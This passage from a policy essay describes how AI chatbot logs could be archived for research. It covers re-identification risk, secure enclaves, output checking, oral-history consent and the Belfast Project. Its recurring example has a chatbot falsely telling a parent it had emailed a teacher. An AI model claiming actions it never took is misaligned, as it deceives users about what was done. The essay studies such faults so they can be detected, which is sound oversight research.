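provided the clues are independent. Suppose a user lives in a city of a million people. If 1 in 500 residents is a dental nurse, 2,000 people remain. If 1 in 50 of those recently divorced, 40 remain, and if 1 in 200 keeps bees, the expected number is 0.2, so the user is probably the only one. Real clues often overlap, which makes the narrowing slower, but each could come from a different conversation that seems harmless when someone reads it alone.

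Lermen and colleagues measured this effect by matching people's posts in a general film forum on Reddit to their posts in more specialised ones. At 90% precision, they correctly matched 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

An unusual event can narrow the search as much as several ordinary clues. If 12 people were injured in a local ferry accident, a user who describes being hurt in it is one of 12 candidates instead of one of a million, and news reports may name them. Chatbots can also prompt users to reveal such details. Ko and colleagues point out that a search for "knee pain" reveals little, but a chatbot may ask how the injury happened, and the user may then say when and where.

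This makes some of the most valuable research records especially hard to protect, such as the long histories of people in delusional spirals, particularly if journalists have already written about the person. A short, impersonal chat carries much less risk, provided nobody can link it to the user's other chats.

### Old text and newer models

Ko and colleagues also returned to the AOL searches. They excluded histories in which users had explicitly identified themselves, for example by searching for their own name, and selected 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or interests. For ten of these, a model with web search proposed an identity that the researchers could support with public evidence. The proportion would be much lower across the whole file, because they chose histories with many clues. They also had no list of real identities to confirm the matches.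 Still, a model released almost twenty years after the searches could connect some of the histories to apparently real people, including any searches about their health, debts or families.

Newer models are much better at identifying people. On Wen and Li's sample of 143 interviews before masking, GPT-4.1 Mini with web search identified 42.0% of the people, while GPT-5 Mini, with more reasoning, identified 84.6%. The sample inflates both figures because it contains only interviews in which at least one system had identified the person. Some of the best systems in the study were open models, which people can run without a company's safeguards.

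Transcripts can also become easier to identify as more information becomes public. In the seventh of Li's most confident cases, the scientist's project seemed to be still under review, so there was no published paper to match. Once the paper appears, that transcript may become identifiable even if the model doesn't improve. The same could happen to a chatbot user who later publishes a thesis or speaks to a journalist about an illness.

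The result of a privacy test holds only for the models and public records available when the test is run. If an archive controls access to its logs, it can repeat the test with newer models, remove more details, and withdraw logs if the people in them have become too easy to identify. After publishing the logs, it can correct its own copy but not the copies other people have downloaded.

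## Secure research enclaves and disclosure review

An archive can withdraw a log, or remove more details from it, only while it controls every copy. Statistical offices face the same problem with census returns and tax records, which are useful to researchers but dangerous to publish. Many let approved researchers work on the records inside a secure enclave, and staff check every result before it leaves.

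The rules for enclaves often follow a framework that splits the decision about access into five questions. In the version on *The Five Safes*, they are roughly these:

- Projects: is this use of the data lawful, ethical and sensible?
- People: can the researchers be trusted with it?
- Data: how much could the records themselves reveal?
- Settings: does the workplace prevent misuse and mistakes?
- Outputs: could the results expose anyone?

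*Using the Five Safes* recommends judging the answers together because the controls work in combination. An enclave can hold very detailed records if it strictly limits who can use them and what they can take out. Conversation logs would need such an enclave, since most people in the interview tests described earlier were still identifiable after their names were masked.

### From application to published result

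The United States has a network of enclaves called Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs), mostly on college campuses and inside Federal Reserve Banks. A researcher who wants census data first talks to a centre's administrator, then submits a proposal. Under the U.S. Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, at least two subject specialists review the proposal, alongside staff who check policy, privacy risk and whether the data are available. The review takes up to 12 weeks.

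After approval, the researcher gives fingerprints, attends an interview and waits for a background investigation. Work usually can't start for at least three to four months. Successful applicants swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality. Wrongful disclosure carries a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both, according to ARDC, the centre in Atlanta.

Researchers in a centre have no phone or internet. New researchers must start on site, though some can later work remotely. Under the FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024), researchers may not discuss uncleared results outside the secure facilities, even with members of their own team. An administrator checks their results and passes them to a disclosure avoidance officer, who refers difficult cases to a review board. The Census Bureau now advises allowing six weeks for this process.

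The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs a similar but somewhat faster service, which had 868 active projects in July 2026. In the year to September 2026, ONS took a median of 50 working days to approve a project, including the time applicants spent answering questions, and a median of 17 more to provide the data. The averages were 56 and 33 days, so some projects waited much longer.

Such delays inconvenience census researchers but could ruin a study of an AI model. Suppose a researcher applied on 5 December 2026 to read GPT-5.1's logs under the American timetable. With a 12-week review and a three-month clearance, they would open the first log in late May 2027, almost two months after OpenAI's standard API stops serving the model. An AI archive would have to clear a pool of readers in advance, so that each new study needed only project approval.

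Cost also limits who can use the American centres. Access fees vary by location, and linking outside records about individuals to census data costs at least $25,000 per dataset. America's DataHub (2023) planned a pilot to address "known cost barriers" and reach people outside the large research universities that have traditionally used the centres.

### What output checkers look for

The basic check is whether each count meets a minimum. Suppose researchers find 151 conversations in which one of two models falsely claimed to have done something, and they sort the cases by subject. Only one subject has a count below the minimum, so the checker withholds that number.

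| Subject | Model A | Model B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 41 | 23 | 64 |
| Travel | 36 | hidden | 40 |
| Health | 28 | 19 | 47 |
| Total | 105 | 46 | 151 |

Anyone can recover the hidden number by subtraction, since 40 − 36 = 4. Hiding the 36 as well does not help, because a reader can calculate it from the rest of its column (105 − 41 − 28 = 36). The checker has to hide at least four numbers, such as both figures for travel and both for health. A reader can then work out only that the original number lies between 0 and 23. The researchers could instead recalculate the totals without the small cell, provided nobody has published the original totals elsewhere.

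Minimum counts for releasing results vary widely. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control*, which covers research on English health records, requires researchers to redact anything based on a count of seven or fewer. In a study of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) reported only figures that covered more than 200 users. Under UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), no table, chart or text may leave the enclave if it contains a count below 10, including zero.

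Banning the release of zero counts makes sense for health data, where "none of the patients at this clinic recovered" reveals something about every patient there. The same ban would be counterproductive for model faults, because finding no case of some behaviour in 300,000 conversations is a useful result and exposes nobody.

A count of model faults differs from a count of people, which is a reason to prefer judgement to fixed limits. Ritchie (2021), in *Ten is the safest number that there's ever been*, distinguishes rules-based systems, where the minimum count is a hard limit, from principles-based systems, where it matters less and a researcher can argue that a particular small number is harmless. Under a principles-based system, a researcher could make the case for releasing a single strange reply, which a hard limit would always block.

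Large counts can also reveal information about individuals. OpenSAFELY warns researchers about statements that hold for a whole group, such as "every patient with this condition needed a certain treatment". If a result shows that all 60 employees who used a firm's chatbot asked it about redundancy pay, the employer learns that each of them asked, even though 60 is well above any usual minimum count.

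Checkers must also keep track of everything a project has released. Each published figure narrows down what the underlying records could be, and an attacker with enough figures may be able to reconstruct some of those records. The U.S. Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026) require extra review once a project releases more than 5,000 estimates from a sample, or more than one estimate for every 30 people or firms in the sample.

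### Why text is harder to check

These methods are designed for numerical output. The Census Bureau allows statistical estimates to leave its centres but never information about a particular person, household or business. Even a researcher's written notes need a full review, because notes are imprecise and their risk is hard to judge. A transcript could not leave the centres under these rules, whatever it contained.

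Enclaves have little experience of releasing text. Green, Ritchie and colleagues, in *What are the output disclosure control issues associated with qualitative data?*, found little or no general guidance for checking it. They point out that even complicated numerical data end up as tables, while qualitative data can be interviews, court records or videos, each needing different protection. According to *Qualidata in Secure Data Facilities?*, from the UK Data Service, enclaves do not offer sensitive qualitative data at all, mainly because there are no agreed review guidelines.

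*Qualitative Data*, a guide for output checkers, acknowledges that redaction software misses identifying context. The Association for Psychological Science's *Practical Protections* describes this problem in interviews with survivors of sexual assault, where the perpetrator may try to recognise a participant from the answers. A reader could also compare a transcript with public court records to identify a participant. Similarly, an ex-husband or employer who appears in a chatbot log could recognise the user more easily than a stranger could.

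Green (2026) argues in *Stewarding qualitative data* that removing details can itself do harm, because the details that make a story recognisable are often the ones that give it meaning. Reviewers trained on statistics may treat a passage as risky just because it is unusual. Green's main concern is injustice to the people whose accounts reviewers alter. This concern applies to the user's half of a conversation but not to the chatbot's replies, though careless cuts to those replies can still destroy evidence of how the model behaved.

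### Clinical notes, health records and crisis messages

The best precedent for sharing sensitive text is probably MIMIC, a database that researchers at MIT maintain using records from a Boston hospital. One part, released in 2023, contains about 330,000 discharge summaries, in which doctors describe a patient's stay. Software replaced names and other identifiers with blanks. To get access, researchers must prove who they are, complete a course on research ethics, and sign an agreement not to identify patients or pass on the files. They must also report any identifying detail the software missed.

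Approved users of MIMIC download its clinical notes to their own computers, so it is not an enclave. This makes research much easier, and nobody has to approve each result. But MIMIC's maintainers cannot retrieve a note that later becomes identifiable. They also had to remind users that pasting notes into ChatGPT, or sending them through a company's API, breaks the agreement. Researchers studying AI logs would be especially tempted to do this, since a second model is the obvious tool for sorting the logs.

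Letting researchers download chat logs seems riskier than letting them download hospital notes. Doctors write notes for a fairly standard purpose, while chatbot users may paste in a divorce petition, a colleague's email or their own diary. MIMIC's approach of allowing downloads could suit short, impersonal conversations, but not the chat histories of people in delusional spirals.

OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyse the records of patients in England without handing over the data. Researchers write their code using dummy data, and the platform runs the finished code where two software suppliers already hold the records. Researchers see only summary results, which trained checkers review before release. The platform also publishes the code and a log of every run, so outsiders can see what each project did.

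AI companies could adopt much of this. A researcher could send the same grading program to three companies and combine the counts without moving any conversations. As with other aggregate queries, though, someone would still have to read some of the text to discover new faults or remove false alarms.

Crisis Text Line, a US charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message, often about suicide or abuse, holds conversations much like the most sensitive AI logs. It has let selected academics study de-identified conversations under controlled conditions. In January 2022, Politico reported that the charity had also shared data with Loris.ai, a customer-service software company it had created and partly owned. Texters had nominally agreed to this through a link to about 50 paragraphs of terms. Within days of the report, the charity ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data.

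Critics objected mainly to how the conversations were used, rather than to any leak. The charity said it had removed personal details, but people who text a helpline in a crisis do not expect their messages to help a company sell software. Under the Five Safes, this was more a failure of "safe projects" than of "safe data". An AI archive would face the same anger if a company could use it to improve its products, so its rules should forbid commercial use even of well-protected logs.

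### When outsiders cannot check what a company supplied

Even perfect protection does not ensure that an enclave holds the right records. Social Science One, founded by two political scientists in 2018, arranged for academics to study Facebook data. In 2020, Facebook released figures on who had viewed and shared about 38 million web links, with noise added to guarantee differential privacy. Researchers used the figures to study misinformation.

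In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the figures Facebook had given researchers did not match a separate report it had published. Facebook then admitted that the data left out about half of its US users, those whose political leaning it could not infer. It blamed a technical error and apologised. The mistake had gone unnoticed for more than a year because outsiders had no raw records to count, and Giglietto found it only because Facebook had published a second set of figures.

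An AI archive could use chat histories that users download and choose to share as a second source. A checker could then see whether those conversations appear in the company's sample frame, the full list from which it draws logs for research. If the company had accidentally left out 5% of conversations at random, a check of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing conversation. The check would work better if the 60 came from many people, since an error like Facebook's affects whole groups of users.

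This would not catch a company that deliberately removed its worst cases. If those made up 1 in 100,000 conversations, the checker would need about 300,000 donated conversations to have a good chance of noticing. The company could provide a stronger safeguard by publishing a daily cryptographic fingerprint of its new logs. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the text, but it would no longer match the logs if anyone later altered or removed a record. Users must still be able to delete their chats, so the company would have to record each deletion and its reason, and an auditor would have to sample those records.

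### The path of one transcript

Suppose a parent in a small village asks a chatbot to draft a letter to their son's head teacher, Mrs Calder, about the son's rare illness. The chatbot drafts it and adds, "I have sent this to Mrs Calder and asked her not to mention it to you," although it has no email tool. The parent ignores the remark and thanks the chatbot for the letter, so the conversation contains no complaint or change of mood that would mark it as unusual.

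Researchers looking for unknown faults cannot name them in an application. The Census Bureau accepts that researchers will not know every detail in advance, but it expects them to describe their methods and the results they hope to release. An AI archive could instead approve a search plan. The plan might cover 300,000 conversations with one model, use a program to flag cases where the model falsely claims to have done something, limit how many flagged logs the team may open, and allow the release of at most 20 short excerpts. The archive could also decide where researchers may work based on how sensitive the logs are. ONS's *Service updates* describes four levels of access, ranging from data available only in a safe room to data available over an approved home connection. A short chat about spreadsheets might suit the home connection, but a chat containing a family's private details would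 belong in the safe room.

The program flags the parent's conversation, along with many false alarms. Reading the roughly 10,000 flagged logs in the earlier example would take one person 21 full working weeks in a room without a phone. Clearing and paying readers may therefore cost more than the computers.

The researcher first checks the transcript for innocent explanations, looking for a joke or role-play in the earlier messages and an email program in the tool records. If the log does not list the available tools, they cannot tell whether the claim was false. They then want to rerun the prompt, which ordinary enclaves would not allow. The American centres have no internet connection, and ONS forbids researchers to bring machine-learning model files in or take them out. The ban on taking them out is sensible, because a model trained on private records can memorise parts of those records.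 To allow reruns, an AI archive would need either an approved copy of each model inside the enclave or a sealed connection to the company's servers.

Suppose the researcher runs the prompt 1,000 times and, in three replies, the model claims to have sent the letter. The elicitation probability is then about 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06% to 0.9%. A checker who applied a minimum count of 10 would withhold this result, although the three are model replies, not people. The archive's rules should treat counts from such reruns separately from counts of people.

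Next, a privacy reviewer checks what the researcher wants to publish. The village, the illness and the teacher's name must be removed. The reviewer must also consider that Mrs Calder might recognise the letter even without those details. The surest test would be to ask a model with web search to identify the family from the excerpt, but that means sending the excerpt outside the enclave. A reviewer could run the test through a service that promises to store nothing, using only text that has already passed a human check.

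A second reviewer considers whether the text would teach misuse. This text would not, but a prompt that got round the model's safeguards might be too risky to release, like the workarounds in Anthropic's pilot. An archive could then describe the fault publicly, keep the prompt for approved readers, and set a date to reconsider once the company has had time to fix the problem. It should also publish how many passages it has withheld on these grounds, because the risk of misuse is a convenient excuse for hiding an embarrassing failure.

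### Four ways to publish it

The researcher now has to decide what readers outside the enclave will see.

| What the researcher publishes | What it offers readers | What it loses as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model's words only | The exact wording of the fault | The user's side, so readers cannot rule out a joke or role-play |
| A paraphrase | The general idea | The wording, and any way to tell whether the researcher exaggerated |
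| A constructed prompt that reproduces the behaviour | A test that others can run | Proof that it happened in real use; the test itself once the model is gone |
| A description checked by a second reader | Two people's agreement about what happened | The text itself |

Quoting only the model can still reveal private information, because chatbots repeat what users tell them. This reply contains the teacher's name. Even with the name removed, an exact quotation is easy to search for. If the parent had posted a screenshot of the odd reply on a forum, anyone could connect the published quotation to that forum account.

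Paraphrasing makes such a search harder, and UCSB Library's *Handling and Sharing Qualitative Data Responsibly and Effectively* lists rephrasing quotations as one way to protect participants. But paraphrasing can also remove the model behaviour being studied. A hurried paraphrase could change a false claim ("I have sent this") into an offer the model cannot fulfil ("I can send this"), or the reverse.

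The constructed prompt is the only form that outsiders can test. The researcher invents a different parent, illness and letter, then looks for a version that produces the same false claim. At a rate of 0.3%, the researcher would need about 1,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If they try 20 versions and publish the one with the most failures, they will probably overstate the rate, because that version's high count was partly due to chance. They should run it again and publish the new count. Even then, a company could fairly reply that an artificial prompt does not show what happens to its customers.

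Having a second reader check the description answers that objection. The second reader opens the transcript without seeing the first reader's conclusions and answers a few factual questions, such as whether the model claimed to have sent something, whether it had a tool that could do so, and whether the user had asked it to pretend. Questions that require more interpretation would work less well. When Hicke and Tomlinson each judged whether a chatbot had completed the user's task in a sample of public conversations, they agreed on only 62% of them, largely because they treated chats with no clear task differently.

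The constructed prompt and the checked description make up for each other's main weakness, so the researcher should publish both where possible, along with the model's exact words if they reveal nothing about the user. For the parent's chat, quoting "I have sent this" would be enough. Each published case should have a permanent record number so that another approved reader can open the same transcript. ONS can reopen a closed project with its files exactly as the researchers left them, which is a partial precedent. If the user has the right to withdraw the log, the transcript may eventually become unavailable, and the second reader's description will then be the best evidence left.

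### Who could run the enclave

An enclave is easiest to set up at an AI company, because the company already has the logs, the models and people who understand both, and no conversation has to leave its servers. Microsoft's controls on the Copilot study were strict. Filters removed personal details before Hicke and Tomlinson received the data, models classified the conversations on secure systems, and the researchers analysed files containing only the classifications and other measurements. Because Microsoft could not release the conversations, Hicke and Tomlinson repeated the study on WildChat and published the code for that version.

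Because of this protection, Hicke and Tomlinson checked their completion labels by reading public WildChat conversations, so they do not know how often the classifier mislabelled Copilot conversations. More seriously, any company that runs its own enclave decides which logs go in, who may read them and what may come out. Its output reviewers would have to decide whether to release evidence against their employer. Most might do so honestly, but outsiders could not tell whether a redaction was necessary or just convenient for the company.

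A university would be more independent and more used to working with text, as MIT is through MIMIC. But it would depend on companies to keep supplying logs, and perhaps to fund it. Few universities have experience defending data as attractive to hackers as millions of private conversations, and a research group can lose its funding or its director long before an archive has served its purpose.

Statistical agencies have experience running secure research enclaves. According to ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025), the UK service has over 6,000 accredited researchers and 142 datasets. In the United States, the law forbids the Census Bureau from using the information it collects for anything but statistics, but that law is about census data and would not automatically protect chat logs that a company handed over. Research projects at the Bureau must benefit its own programmes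 and may not have a regulatory purpose, and the Bureau expects proposals not to make specific policy recommendations. A study of whether a model is too dangerous to sell would be hard to fit within these rules.

Government services can also close to new research at short notice. NSF's *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (2026) states that by June 2026 the US education statistics agency had stopped taking applications for its data through the shared federal portal and paused its reviews. In Britain, ADR UK's *ONS shares an update on the future of the Secure Research Service* (2025) reports that a newer platform stopped accepting external research, although ONS promised to keep the older service running indefinitely.

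A government safety institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, would be the best judge of text that could teach misuse, because it already tests unreleased models and would know which faults matter. But users might reasonably worry about an institute with ties to the security services holding their accounts of their crimes, immigration problems and politics. A later government might break a promise to use them only for research. The institute also relies on companies' cooperation for much of its other work, which gives it a reason not to offend them.

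None of these hosts should pool the logs of several companies without a strong reason. The companies would keep their own copies, so a pool would give hackers an additional target, with all the logs in one place. An attacker could also link a person's ChatGPT history to their Claude history, and the pool would keep conversations after the companies had deleted theirs. Police and litigants would know to send their requests to the host. Researchers need to compare companies, but they can often do so by sending the same code to each set of records, as OpenSAFELY does.

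The most promising arrangement divides the work between each company and an outside body. The company would hold its own logs in an enclave and run its models there. The outside body, perhaps a university and a safety institute together, would approve projects, employ the output reviewers and audit the logs for completeness. The company could object to a release on a short list of grounds, such as privacy or misuse, but the outside reviewers would decide. The UK Statistics Authority's *Public Registers* already list each accredited project with its researchers and the protected data they used. An AI archive could publish a similar register that also lists every refusal and redaction, with the reason.

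This still leaves the company in physical control of the logs. It could end the arrangement, or delete the logs when its own retention period ran out, unless a contract or law prevented it. To guard against that, the outside body could keep its own copies of the transcripts behind published findings, along with the model's settings and the reviewers' notes. A few thousand logs would be a much less tempting target than a few hundred million, and later researchers are most likely to want to check these ones.

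## Consent modelled on oral history

An enclave controls who can read a transcript, but it does not settle whether the person who wrote it agreed to its use in research. Oral historians have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They record people talking at length about their lives, often under their real names, so that strangers can use the recordings long after everyone involved has died. They call the person they interview the narrator.

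### How oral historians obtain consent

Oral historians usually ask for two agreements, one before the interview and one after. Under the Oral History Association's *OHA Statement on Ethics* (2018), the interviewer first explains the project's aims and risks and documents that the narrator knowingly agrees to take part. The interviewer must also explain that, once an interview is open, anyone may use it in any number of ways. Interviewers should take care "not to make promises that they cannot keep".

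After the interview, the narrator should have a chance to review the recording or transcript. They can delete passages, correct mistakes, add clarifications, keep the interview closed until a set date (an embargo), or refuse to release it. The Oral History Association's *Oral History Best Practices* (2018) recommends that the narrator sign the legal release at this stage, when they know what they are releasing, because sensitive subjects may have come up during the conversation.

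The release is often a deed of gift, a signed agreement in which the narrator gives the interview to an archive and sets conditions on its use. The Louie B. Nunn Center for Oral History's *Deed of Gift* (2025) transfers legal title and copyright to the University of Kentucky, but the narrator remains free to use the interview. Narrators can require researchers to get written permission during the narrator's lifetime, or close the interview until a date they choose. They can also write their own restriction, but it must have an end date or a condition that the archive can verify. Without this rule, the archive could be preserving recordings that nobody is ever allowed to hear.

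Other archives give narrators less control. The Baylor University Institute for Oral History's *Oral History Deed-of-Gift Agreement* (2017) lets narrators leave the interview process at any time and review the result, but it gives the university all rights and has no space for restrictions. The University of Alaska Fairbanks accepts only limited restrictions. For example, an author can keep interviews for a book closed for at most two years, even if the book is still unpublished.

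The Oral History Association's *For Participants in Oral History Interviews* (2018) tells narrators that they can withdraw after recording and, in many cases, after signing. But once an interview is public or in an archive, it may be impossible to remove completely, so the interviewer should, if possible, give a date after which withdrawal will be difficult. It also warns that a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence, can override an embargo.

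### Why US research rules treat oral history separately

US universities have ethics boards that review research on people. According to Indiana University's *Institutional Review Boards*, federal rules required these boards to review oral history projects from 1991 until January 2018. The rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. The revised rules exclude oral history, journalism and biography when they focus directly on the specific people they collect information about.

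The exclusion reflects a difference in purpose. A medical researcher studies a patient to learn about patients in general, and usually does not need to publish the patient's name. An oral historian records what one particular person did and remembers, and the account may lose much of its value if nobody knows who gave it.

A chat archive would have more in common with medical research than with oral history. Its researchers would want to know how models behave in general, and the user's identity would rarely matter. The archive could still obtain consent the way oral historians do, but it should not expect to share their exemption from ethics review.

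The method differs from three other kinds of consent:

- **A one-time click** on a company's terms comes before the first message, so users agree without knowing what they will later write.
- **Broad consent**, common in collections of tissue samples and health records, covers future studies that nobody has designed yet, within stated limits. This suits a search for unknown faults, but it asks people to trust whoever approves those studies.
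- **Dynamic consent** uses a website or app to tell people about new studies and let them change their choices over the years. It gives them more control, but many may stop answering, and the archive has to keep a link between each log and its author.

A narrator who signs a deed of gift, by contrast, makes a detailed decision about one finished record, and the archive may never need to contact them again. This decision is better informed than consent given by a click, although the narrator still cannot foresee every use. The scientists in Anthropic's published interviews had also agreed to public release, but it is unclear whether they could review their transcripts first.

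### The Belfast Project

Boston College's Belfast Project shows what can happen when an archive promises too much. From 2001 to 2006, the project recorded people who had taken part in the Troubles, the conflict in Northern Ireland that began in the late 1960s. The journalist Ed Moloney directed it, and Anthony McIntyre, a former member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), interviewed 26 people from the republican side. The project also recorded 14 members of Protestant paramilitary groups and one member of law enforcement.

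*In re* (2012), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Boston, describes the promises made to interviewees. Before the project began, the college's librarian, Robert O'Neill, told Moloney that he could not guarantee that the college could refuse a court order. Moloney's contract therefore required the project to guarantee interviewees' conditions only "to the extent American law allows". The agreements given to interviewees left those words out. They restricted access until the interviewee's death, unless the interviewee approved it earlier, and stated that "the ultimate power of release shall rest with me".

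As a practical precaution, the project also labelled the interviews with codes, and only O'Neill and Moloney were supposed to have the key. The project's leaders kept the tapes in Massachusetts because they decided the tapes would be safe only in the United States.

In 2010 Moloney published a book based on interviews with two men who had since died, one of them the former IRA member Brendan Hughes. News reports revealed that Dolours Price, another former IRA member, had given interviews to a Boston-area university. She had reportedly admitted involvement in the killing of four people, including Jean McConville, a mother whom the IRA murdered in 1972.

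British authorities investigating McConville's death asked the US government for help under a treaty. In May 2011 the college received subpoenas for the Hughes and Price interviews, and in August for anything in the archive about McConville's abduction and death. The college handed over the Hughes material, because his death had ended the restriction, and asked a court to cancel the other subpoenas.

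The district judge refused and, after reading the interviews in private, ordered the college to hand over Price's interviews and, in January 2012, another 85. Moloney and McIntyre sued separately, arguing that the subpoenas violated their right to free speech. The appeals court rejected their case in July 2012, holding that a promise of confidentiality does not by itself protect research from a criminal subpoena. The court added that the situation was "clearly avoidable", though more honest agreements would not have given the researchers a constitutional right to refuse.

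The college had more success with its own appeal. The First Circuit confirmed in *In re* (2013) that judges can review such subpoenas, and it reduced the number of interviews to be released from 85 to 11. The lower court had ordered the release of all 42 interviews with one person, "Z", although only two contained relevant information. An archive that loses the main argument can therefore still protect most of its records by asking a judge to check each one.

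The codes gave Z little protection. The Heights, Boston College's student newspaper, relayed a report that the college could not find the key identifying three of the seven interviewees whose tapes were still in dispute. But Z had mentioned a divorce, an arrest, a brother called Billy and time in prison with the republican politician Gerry Adams, and had repeatedly called himself Ivor. In *R v Ivor Bell* (2019), the Belfast Crown Court judge called the evidence that Z was Bell overwhelming. Police also arrested Adams after obtaining the tapes but released him without charge, according to The Pensive Quill (2019), McIntyre's website.

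Prosecutors charged Bell with encouraging McConville's murder. By the time of the hearing he was 82, had dementia and was unfit to stand trial, so a jury had to decide only whether he had done what prosecutors alleged. The judge excluded the tapes. Bell had spoken under a "false guarantee" that nothing would be released before his death, which left him free to lie, exaggerate and settle scores as well as to tell the truth. The judge also found that McIntyre was biased against Adams, and that the committee meant to oversee the project had never existed.

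The jury acquitted Bell on 17 October 2019 after prosecutors offered no further evidence, according to the Public Prosecution Service's *PPS statement regarding the acquittal of Ivor Bell*. The Irish Times' *Ivor Bell found not guilty of soliciting murder of Jean McConville* reports that the Boston College historian Kevin O'Neill testified that people now cite the project as an example of bad practice in the field. Moloney rejected the accusation of bias and predicted that people would come to see the interviews as very important, according to The Irish Times' *Ivor Bell ruling may jeopardise future Troubles prosecutions*.

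The false promise exposed the people who relied on it and made their testimony less reliable. A chat archive can mostly avoid the reliability problem by asking for consent after the conversation, because a promise made then cannot influence what a user has already written. To avoid exposing users in the same way, it has to tell them that a court may order it to hand over their logs.

An archive that warns contributors properly about the risk will probably lose some of its most revealing logs, and it should accept that. McIntyre stated that neither he nor his interviewees would have taken part if they had known about the risk, and O'Neill, the librarian, doubted that any paramilitary would have. An archive should also keep track of its paperwork. Boston College could not find Price's signed agreement, and nobody could trace Bell's.

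### Certificates of confidentiality

In the US, a certificate of confidentiality protects research participants better than a promise, because it forbids researchers to disclose identifiable, sensitive information about them, even in response to a subpoena. NIH, the US medical research agency, automatically issues certificates to studies it funds that collect such information (NIH, 2017). Projects without federal funding can apply for one, but NIH does not have to approve the request.

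The restrictions also apply to other researchers who receive copies of the protected information, which would suit an archive. The protection would also outlast the original project, because an older rule in the Code of Federal Regulations makes it permanent for anyone who took part while the certificate was in force.

The protection has gaps, however. Researchers may still disclose information when the person consents or when other laws require a report, as they may for child abuse or some infectious diseases. A certificate for an archive would not protect the AI company's original log, so police could still ask the company for a conversation or look for it on the user's phone. An archive outside the United States could not rely on a certificate.

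It is also unclear which donated chats would qualify for a certificate. NIH's *Certificates of Confidentiality Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* describes certificates as protecting people in biomedical, behavioural, clinical and other health-related research. A study of delusional spirals would probably fit, but a general archive of model faults might not, even though it could include chats about cancer as well as spreadsheets. An archive that called itself oral history to avoid ethics review would weaken its case further, since certificates are for research on human subjects.

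The application route can also close. In May 2025, while renewing an administrative approval, NIH stopped accepting requests from projects it did not fund, according to its *Certificate of Confidentiality (CoC) System is Temporarily Unavailable*. The system had reopened by September, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *CoCs for Non-NIH-Funded Research* (2025). An archive should therefore obtain its certificate before it asks anyone for a log, and tell users plainly if it has none.

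### What chatbot users accept

The best available evidence on users' views comes from *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Participants classified 14 kinds of personal information as "not sensitive", "sensitive" or "highly sensitive". For chatbot conversations, 82% chose "sensitive" or "highly sensitive", and participants considered these conversations more sensitive than emails or social media posts. Even so, 47.0% had discussed health with ChatGPT and 35.3% had discussed their finances.

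Each person then read 30 short scenarios in which someone received their ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate and how concerning each one was. The scenarios varied seven details at random:

- who received the conversations, such as a hospital, a technology company or a university researcher
- where the recipient was based
- the purpose, such as advertising or studying the risks of AI to society
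- which conversations they received
- whether the user had consented or knew about the sharing
- whether the conversations were anonymous
- whether someone had removed identifying details

Only the last three had a detectable effect on the 9,000 pairs of ratings. This supports asking for consent and suggests that an archive cannot rely on a university's name or a worthy purpose to persuade people. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to sharing no matter who receives the data, or that the scenarios may have missed the distinctions that matter to them. People who read 30 similar paragraphs in a row may also stop paying attention to some details.

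The scenarios may also make sharing look safer than it is. They described the data as anonymous, with personal details already removed, but tests on real transcripts show that people often remain identifiable. Users might be less accepting if they were told this.

On average, the respondents were also unwilling to give a chatbot access to their search history, email or devices, even in exchange for a subscription worth $200 a month. But 300 people gave their ChatGPT histories to InVivoGPT for a few dollars, so average attitudes are a poor guide to what particular people will do. The survey had no question about whether people would give an archive a single conversation they had reviewed. Asking real users to do this in a small pilot would be more informative than another survey.

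### A consent form for chat logs

In the earlier example, a parent's chatbot falsely claimed to have sent a letter to the head teacher, Mrs Calder. About a week after the conversation, a request could appear in the parent's account, showing the full transcript and offering four separate choices, none selected in advance.

| Choice | What the user allows | How long withdrawal works |
|---|---|---|
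| Counting | Software classifies the log, and only totals leave the enclave | Until the archive publishes the total |
| Enclave reading | Approved researchers read the log and rerun its prompts | At any time, for future reading |
| Quotation | Researchers publish excerpts that the user has approved | Until publication |
| Public release | Anyone can download the reviewed log | Until the release date |

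The parent might allow counting and reading in an enclave but refuse the rest. Tran and colleagues did not test these choices, but their results give some reason to separate them by what happens to the text rather than by who receives it.

As in oral history, the parent could remove passages before giving the log to the archive. The archive should mark each gap and should not let anyone rewrite the model's replies. It could also invite the parent to add a note, such as "I wasn't joking, and I thought it had really sent the letter," to give researchers information they couldn't get from the transcript alone.

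An embargo needs more care than it does in oral history. Embarrassment often fades with time, but the risk of identification can grow, so the archive should repeat its privacy tests before an embargo ends. A long embargo can also outlast the model. If the parent closed the log completely for five years, researchers might no longer be able to rerun the prompt when it opened. A better embargo would cover quotation and public release, while letting researchers use the log inside the enclave if the parent has allowed it.

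Like the Nunn Center, the archive should require every embargo to have an end date or a condition the archive can verify. It should also tell users the exact date of public release and remind them beforehand. European law lets people withdraw consent at any time, so users could still withdraw after release, but the archive would no longer control copies that others had made.

Withdrawal also depends on finding the log. The company could keep the link between the user and the archive's record number, so the archive never learns the user's name. But if the company lost that link, as Boston College reportedly lost part of its key, the user could no longer withdraw. A random withdrawal code given to the user would be a backup.

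The promise could be short: "We will keep this log closed until 1 January 2032, unless the law requires us to disclose it." This is less reassuring than the Belfast agreements, but the archive could keep that promise.

### People who cannot easily consent

The parent's consent does not cover Mrs Calder. The University of Alaska Fairbanks requires a release from every narrator on a recording, but that does not protect the people they talk about. Asking Mrs Calder for permission could make matters worse, because it might reveal what the parent had told the chatbot about the school. The archive should instead limit what the parent can authorise. Researchers could read the log in the enclave, but they would have to remove Mrs Calder from any quotation. The archive should refuse public release if the conversation still identified another person.

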